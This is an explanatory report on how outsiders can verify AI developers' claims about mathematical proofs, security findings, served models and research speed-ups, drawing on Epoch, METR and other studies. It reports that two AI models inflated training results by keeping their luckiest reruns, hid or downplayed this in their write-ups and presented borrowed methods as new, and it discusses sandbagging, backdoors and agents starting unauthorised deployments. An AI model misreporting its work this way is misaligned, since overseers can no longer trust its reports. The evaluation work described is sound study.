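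The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI published an AI-found refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) a day later. In a 2^o(n) running time, the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the hypothesised bound fails for every δ > 0.

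A Lean check establishes that the formal theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to read that theorem and decide whether it matches the announced result (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Szeider did this for OpenAI's result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and judged that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

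Szeider then calculated the input size at which the new algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, which OpenAI's paper had left out. The version that achieves the paper's main bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm saves no time on any input that a computer could hold. Szeider used only the paper's parameters and a Python script that anyone can run. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

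Even the developer may not fully understand such a proof. Anthropic's paper appeared on the site Hexagon with the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Readers can accept the theorem without understanding the whole proof because the paper has a Lean version.

### Who found the proof, and with how much help

An announcement of a proof usually makes two claims besides the theorem itself, that a model found the proof and that it did so with a certain amount of help and money. Both are about events inside a company, and different evidence bears on them:

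| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The proof | Everyone |
| The model found the proof | Prompts, records of the agents' work, training data | The developer |
| It needed only the stated help and money | All of these, plus abandoned runs, staff messages and computing records | The developer |

OpenAI reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the Navier–Stokes proof, which came 88 hours after the first agents started. It says they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. These figures are consistent with each other, since 10,000 agents writing for 88 hours would average about 41 tokens per second each, a normal speed for a large model. This is only weak evidence that the figures are true, because someone inventing them could also have made them consistent.

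The post doesn't give a dollar cost. At $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize now uses for o3-preview, the output alone would cost $10.4 million. An outside group with the same model could not have afforded the same search.

OpenAI's staff also did a good deal to steer the work. They chose the problems and assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity), staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. These interventions don't mean that a person supplied the mathematical idea, but "the model solved it in 88 hours" is a poor summary because it leaves out people's repeated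 decisions about where to direct the computation.

The 88-hour figure also comes from a success that OpenAI selected from several attempts. Its agents had worked on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens in total. More than half of those tokens went to work other than the Navier–Stokes proof.

Outside researchers can sometimes afford to repeat a result but can't get the model. According to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function using 31 million output tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. That is roughly what AISI allowed for a single attempt in its largest software-repair tests. At $80 per million tokens, it would cost about $2,500, which a university could pay. Anthropic also disclosed that an employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt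 the Riemann hypothesis itself, and that its first 650 ideas failed. He asked it to try again, and about 60 subagents then worked for a day and a half.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, "largely autonomously". The theorem was already known to be true, because Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the news was who formalised it and with how much help. Lean can confirm the proof, but not how much help Claude had.

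### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration with no official involvement by either employer. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex. Late on 7 September they published a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day.

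Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had approached the prize problem through a smooth force, as he and Alpöge had, and he knew of almost nobody else doing so. By his account, OpenAI first told him that its model had simply been given the problem statement, but he learned during the same conversation that a whole team had been working on the problem. Scientific American reports his allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the model had access to Buckmaster's prompts but would not say whether it had been trained on user data. Buckmaster also says that when he talked of going public, he was asked "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as the headline of its article. He does not claim to know that OpenAI used his work.

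OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and only later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It offered them a joint announcement and a look at all its prompts, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. Its own Euler result, by contrast, involves no outside force. Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit and has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

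OpenAI's position on training data became firmer. In its post, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Buckmaster dates the Euler breakthrough to 15 August, so the denial covers the prompts that mattered most. It doesn't cover the preliminary drafts from the preceding months, so the earlier concession still applies to them. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that there is no proof that the pair's private work trained the model.

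Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The similarity between the two approaches is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI used private drafts. But the differences between the proofs don't rule it out, because a hint about which direction to take might not show in the final argument. As with FrontierMath, only OpenAI's training records could settle the question.

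The dispute matters less for the claim that OpenAI's system can do research mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced a Navier–Stokes proof, so even if their drafts had helped, the system still had to get from those drafts to the prize problem. How much they helped, if at all, remains uncertain. The dispute may also make outsiders warier of developers' tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use those tools for unpublished discoveries.

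### What a second laboratory's result adds

Once a proof has passed a Lean check and people have read the formal statement, a second proof adds little evidence that the theorem is true, but it adds more evidence that AI systems can find such proofs. Suppose each of two developers has a 10% chance of having concealed decisive human help. If they acted independently, the chance that both did is 1%. If both had the same outside hint, or the same commercial reason to exaggerate, the chance could be much closer to 10%.

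The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis look reasonably independent. Anthropic's paper says its model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If the date is right, the model cannot have copied OpenAI's published proof. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), a report from the Russian science site N + 1, also describes the discoveries as independent. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the date and the absence of human input.

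A rumour can weaken independence even if no mathematics leaks. Someone who knows that a problem has been solved will try harder, and may know which answer to look for. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour, although it had separate groups try to prove and to disprove that smooth flows stay smooth.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The proof supports the view that AI help has become powerful in this field, whoever deserves credit for the September work. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because two experts guided the work.

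### Flaws in software

Anthropic reports that Claude has found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption, and mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms. The maintainers of these libraries can check a reported error by examining their own code. However, nobody can safely publish a serious flaw before it is fixed, so very few people can check it at first.

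Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 per cent of the 5,083 flaws.

Counting fixes is a poor way to measure the model's accuracy. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, though maintainers sometimes repair harmless weaknesses as a precaution. A missing fix may only mean that a volunteer hasn't had time to deal with the report. The number of reports that maintainers examined and rejected would be more useful. Independent reviewers could estimate the share of genuine flaws to within about 10 percentage points by examining 100 reports chosen at random, but they would need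 the maintainers' permission to see reports of flaws that haven't been fixed.

After a repair is public, outsiders can also run a released model on the old version of the program to test whether it would have found the same flaw. The result means little if the model's training data included the repair, or if the testers show it only the faulty file, because much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. They should also count false alarms, since a model that flags every line would catch the real flaw too.

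A developer can prove it had a finding by a certain date without revealing the finding. It publishes a hash of its report, which is a short string computed from the text. Finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. After the flaw it found is fixed, the developer releases the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Cryptographic proof of inference applies a similar idea to a model's weights.

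### Proving which model gave an answer

A customer who sends a prompt to a company's server can't tell which model replied. Evaluators have a related problem, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out: they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company now serves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve that addresses both problems. It works as follows:

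1. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and publishes it.
2. The provider runs the model on a prompt x and gets a reply y.
3. It produces a proof that it has weights matching the commitment, and that the model with those weights gives y in response to x.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, x and y.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that is short compared with the computation it covers and reveals nothing further about the weights. A company could therefore let outsiders check its model's replies without revealing the model.

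Until recently such proofs were hopelessly expensive. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, a paper from February 2026, put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Both FlashProve and an earlier system, VerInf, have produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The VerInf figures come from 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site:

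| | FlashProve | VerInf |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100 GPU | One DGX Spark computer |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | About 1 minute | 14.3 hours |
| Size of the proof | 18.78 MB | 93.6 GB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 17.7 hours |

The hardware and the exact tasks differ, so the table overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown factor. FlashProve is also faster when it handles many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports about 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests, against 17 for a single request. Each commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

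FlashProve could not yet cover the Navier–Stokes work. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, but OpenAI's agents wrote about 48,000 for each message they sent. Without that limit, at Maverick's speed, proving all 130 billion output tokens would take one GPU about 37 years, or 1,000 GPUs about two weeks. The proofs would fill about 2.4 petabytes. Proving Claude's 31 million tokens on the zeta function would take one GPU just over three days.

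Checking a random sample would take less work than checking every message. The developer would first commit to a complete record of the work, and an outsider would then choose which messages the developer must prove came from the model. If another model or a person had written 1 per cent of the messages, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one message among 2.7 million were falsely attributed, the same checks would almost certainly miss it, even if it were decisive.

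There are other ways to establish which model ran. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, presented in 2026, shows how a verifier who has the weights can rerun the same inputs and reproduce a chip's rounding exactly, so that rounding cannot explain any difference in the output. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes confidential computing, in which the processor certifies the software it runs, though users must trust the hardware.

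FlashProve's guarantees also depend on its own software. Anthropic's collaborators proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so people still have to compare them.

Even a perfect proof of inference would not show how the model arrived at its answer. Suppose a mathematician solves a problem, pastes the solution into a prompt and asks the model to copy it out. FlashProve could produce a valid proof that the model generated every token of the reply. Publishing the prompt would expose the trick, but the developer could keep the prompt private or train the model on the solution beforehand. The proof also would not show whether a thousand earlier runs had failed. To rule out hidden failures, the developer would have to register each run before it began and account for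 all of them afterwards, and outsiders would need a way to know that it had not run the model elsewhere.

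## What outsiders test and what they find

Outsiders can't run unreleased models, so most of them test public ones. They have published thousands of papers on how well these models diagnose illnesses, write code or answer legal questions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor audited this literature and found that it mostly describes models well behind the best available at the time.

### Measuring the lag

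The audit began with a search of OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, which returned 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. To qualify, a paper had to test a named model on an applied task and report a numerical result. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, screened the titles and abstracts and accepted 18,574 papers.

For each paper, the researchers compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model the public could use on the test date. They ranked both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The version they used covers about 165 models and 1,470 benchmark results, or roughly nine per model. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

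A single overall score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The scores also change as Epoch adds results. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, so a gap of a point or two means little.

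The median gap in the audit was much larger, at 10.45 points. It comes from the 12,668 papers whose models the researchers could score and compare. These differences between named models, all from the audit, show what 10 points amounts to:

| Older or weaker model | Newer or stronger model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 |
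| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude Opus 4 | 16.3 |

The typical paper therefore tested a model almost one product generation behind the best. The best public models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the 10.45-point gap is about ten months of progress. The gap also widened by about 4 points a year, so the models in published tests improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best public ones.

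Some papers were much further behind. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of those papers listed the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap for the whole audit fell to 9.01 points.

### From one model to "AI"

Testing an old model does little harm if readers know which model was tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. They reached that figure by correcting DeepSeek's labels using 231 papers that two people had also labelled. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23 per cent a year.

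The harm comes mainly from negative conclusions, because an old model's failure doesn't show that newer ones would fail. The audit found no sign that papers reporting failures had used especially old models. The gap for papers with negative conclusions was 0.29 points smaller than for those with positive ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Most authors also leave out settings that could change the result. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, 23 (2.2 per cent) stated whether it was on. The figure for full texts was 21.2 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent of full texts reported every applicable setting the researchers looked for.

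### Why the models were old

The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Fewer than one in five full texts included the date of testing. For the other papers, the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The median depends heavily on the assumed delay, falling from 14.84 points with no delay to 3.83 with a delay of 365 days. Most authors may have run their tests much more than six months before publication, in which case 10.45 is too high. Alternatively, authors who record the date may take more care to test a recent model. The 746 papers are also unrepresentative by field, since 28 per cent of medical papers gave a date but only 5 per cent of coding papers did. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers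 and comparing the result with 3.52 would show how much of the difference comes from the dates.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not establish why researchers used older models, but their method narrows the possible reasons. Lack of access to unreleased models explains none of the gap, because the comparison is with models the public could use. Publication delay shouldn't explain it either, since they measured the gap on the test date, though wrongly guessed dates can let some of the delay affect the figure. Delay also makes papers more out of date by the time people read them. Under the 180-day assumption it adds about 4 points, although the researchers warn that the two medians cover slightly different sets of papers.

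Cost could explain part of the gap. In 4,014 papers, the authors could have used a better model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. The median difference was 12.6 points, and in 2,588 of these papers the authors had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. To get some idea of how much cost matters, the auditors planned to repeat the analysis counting only reasonably cheap models as alternatives, but they lacked historical prices. The auditors themselves had planned to classify the papers with GPT-5.4 mini but switched to DeepSeek, partly because it cost about 7 per cent as much per token.

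Cost is a weak excuse for small studies, though. Two hundred medical questions at 2,000 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens, or $32 even at the $80 per million that ARC Prize uses for o3-preview. Cost matters much more for agents that work for hours. Habit, or a wish to match earlier studies, may explain many of the inexpensive cases. Neither cost nor access explains why authors omit the reasoning setting, which takes one sentence to report.

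The audit also doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions are wrong, because nobody reran the tests on newer models. Some of the failures would probably recur. Rerunning a random sample of the negative studies on a current model would show how many of their conclusions still hold.

### Inventing a training method

Some outsiders evaluate the latest public models, and several recent studies test whether those models can do AI research. Developers say a good deal about this but publish few details. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, and said this had saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page document that OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this work.

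Epoch AI directly tested one part of research, inventing a better way to train a language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the experiment, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper on that method.

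Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the part of it that counted achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's share is 2 per cent in Owen's full report of the same title (2026).

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest, which produces the same upward bias as choosing the best of several benchmark scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups also presented methods as new, although the models' reasoning showed that the methods came from earlier work. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought the models had succeeded. Epoch found the problem because it had the transcripts,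 which developers rarely publish for their own successes.

The comparison sets a higher bar for the models than it appears to, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish and left out the many human ideas that failed in the same period. The test also covers only one invention. A developer could run thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, or train a model for this kind of work. So the results are good evidence of what these two models did with 3,000 GPU-hours, but much weaker evidence of the most they could do.

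The test also went out of date quickly. Before Epoch finished its report, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without crediting its source. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Even with this help, no model matched the original method, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

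### Research questions without a known answer

Using unpublished research avoids this problem. Kirgis and colleagues found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in the data a model receives. The papers' authors wrote down their research questions without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and the open web to answer each one, and the original authors graded the resulting paper.

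Ordinary peer review would have been a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of experiments, the conclusions and the writing. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

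Twelve of the paper's co-authors filled in a survey before seeing the results. Most expected the agents to fail. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and ten of them expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. The co-authors were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on them, yet the agents solved all but one without help.

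The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. People stepped in to fix a bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Both agents left more than half their budget unspent, so the budget didn't hold them back, but the scaffold might have. A reader who commented on Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a summary of the study, argued that managing time and deciding when to stop exploring depend on the scaffold as well as the model. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a defect specific to OpenClaw is an unlikely explanation. But neither scaffold was built for research, and the team had yet to test Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.

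Two rejections are also a small sample, which on its own rules out only success rates above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The very low scores are more informative than the number of rejections, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. To limit the influence of that position, they recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews so that other experts can disagree. They could release the full logs for only one of the two projects, because the human paper for the other was still private.

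### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI also tested models on work its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. They stress that 65 per cent doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way there, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

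One of Astra's mistakes is common among outside testers. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about what the models could do.

In November Epoch tested six models again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's own index, so it would have been little help in choosing between them for this kind of work. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

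These scores depend on what Epoch wants from its staff, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. Epoch also dropped a simple charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful, but it makes the average understate progress. A company that wanted to automate this work could also fine-tune a model on years of its own reports and edits, so the scores don't show the best these models could do.

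### Reasoning from a developer's figures

When outsiders can't test a model, they sometimes calculate from figures its developer has published. In its document on the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from using the model, but it didn't explain exactly what they had estimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the most straightforward reading, that the help was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, and estimates how much faster AI would improve as a result.

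Research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because people work faster. The post assumes that if staff work L times as fast and have C times as much computing power, research progresses L^0.55 × C^0.45 times as fast. It also assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, while larger training runs account for the rest. With the computing power unchanged, C is 1 and overall progress speeds up by a factor of

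(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

For L = 4 this gives about 1.75, close to the doubling that Anthropic's risk assessment treats as a dramatic acceleration. The exponent is a guess, and the post describes values from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The factor is about 1.3 at an exponent of 0.3 and about 2.1 at 0.7, so the same survey result can fall on either side of Anthropic's threshold.

The post questions whether the gain was fourfold in this sense and offers a guess of about 1.55. Anthropic said doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about fortyfold. In the formula, that would require an exponent of about 0.25, below even the post's low value. Either Anthropic thinks faster staff matter much less than Redwood Research thinks they do, or its survey measured something else. For example, staff may have estimated how much longer their current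 tasks would take without AI, which can give a much higher number because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Publishing the survey question would clear up much of this.

Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A simple economic model converts this into an estimated productivity gain. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with code, and output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

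This result changes little with how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), the result is 2.7, and if it is a good one (an elasticity of 2), the result is 2.9. But in the first case, AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 17 per cent of their time on it. In the second, coding would be about five times as fast and take up most of their day. Anthropic could tell which case is closer to the truth from its records of how staff spend their time.

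The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Staff may also write programs they would once have thought not worth the trouble. Correcting only for the extra length reduces the gain from 2.8 to about 2.1. Putting each estimate into the formula above gives:

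| Starting point | Staff speed-up | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Survey figure, taken literally | 4 | 1.8 |
| Eightfold code, every line as useful as before | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Eightfold code, corrected for length | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Guess by the author of Redwood's post | 1.55 | 1.2 |

The last three results are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace, though the first may not be. None of the four can show which estimate is right. Settling that takes internal data of the kind METR obtained later in the year.

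Outsiders can also measure productivity if they use public models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than a staff survey. But the study was a small pilot of the method on one well-defined task, and it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds people up compared with using none.

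## Evaluators whom developers let in

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's research is in the company's own records. Developers sometimes show these records, or an unreleased model, to evaluators they choose. ARC Prize tested o3 before its release under such an arrangement. METR, a research organisation, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Those labelled "No company involvement" include evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

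In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

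| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, versions trained without refusals, safety filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, the probability of each token | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, brief statements about the company's own tests | Sampling settings, detailed test methods | Contents of the training data, scaffold design, full test reports and transcripts |
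| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What it supports | Basic assurance and the discovery of obvious weaknesses | More reliable estimates of the most a model can do | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

Researchers call the model access at these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box. Activations are the values a model computes internally as it runs, and gradients show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

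The levels matter most for claims that a model can't do something, since a single success shows that it can. At AL1, evaluators no longer mistake a refusal for an inability, but the result still depends heavily on how well they write prompts. AL2 adds fine-tuning, which can recover abilities that prompts miss, as in *The Elicitation Game*. AL3 lets evaluators search the model's activations for signs of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, and read the company's transcripts to judge whether the company tested the model properly.

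Token probabilities can also save a lot of computation. Suppose a question has a one-token answer and the model gives the right token with probability 0.005. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 800 samples to estimate that probability with a standard error of half its value. An evaluator with AL2 access can get the exact probability from a single request. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length first, because the probability of the final token then depends on which of many possible lines of reasoning the model wrote.

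The access levels differ little in how much time they give evaluators. Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 business days at AL1, yet say evaluators at that level have too little time to design their own tests. In practice evaluators have had less time than that, and AISI and the research group Apollo got under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

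The scheme has no level for the inference budget, even though an evaluator with every kind of access in the table could still miss an ability that appears only after 50 million tokens. Charnock and colleagues think one kind of access can't really replace another, since a hidden backdoor is very hard to find from prompts alone, even with the full training data. Cen and colleagues were more hopeful about substituting one kind for another, but Charnock and colleagues seem right about capability tests.

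### A pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, which depends partly on their abilities. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about the models' abilities and the pace of progress. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small unauthorised deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

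METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish at all.

Two other terms favoured the companies. A company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it had approved information for the report. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing worrying results, the public report would look the same as if only four had ever taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

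METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies was one reason it offered the silent exit in the pilot, and that this need made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but these admissions give more reason to worry about omissions than about false statements, and they make the report a poor guide to which company's models were the most capable. A reader commenting on the summary argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

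### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR's next large project looked at one company in more depth, and its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's time.

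METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. It also studied data on training methods, computing power, headcount, staff use of AI and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. The data also included forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that METR takes no pay for such work, though it accepts access and free tokens from developers.

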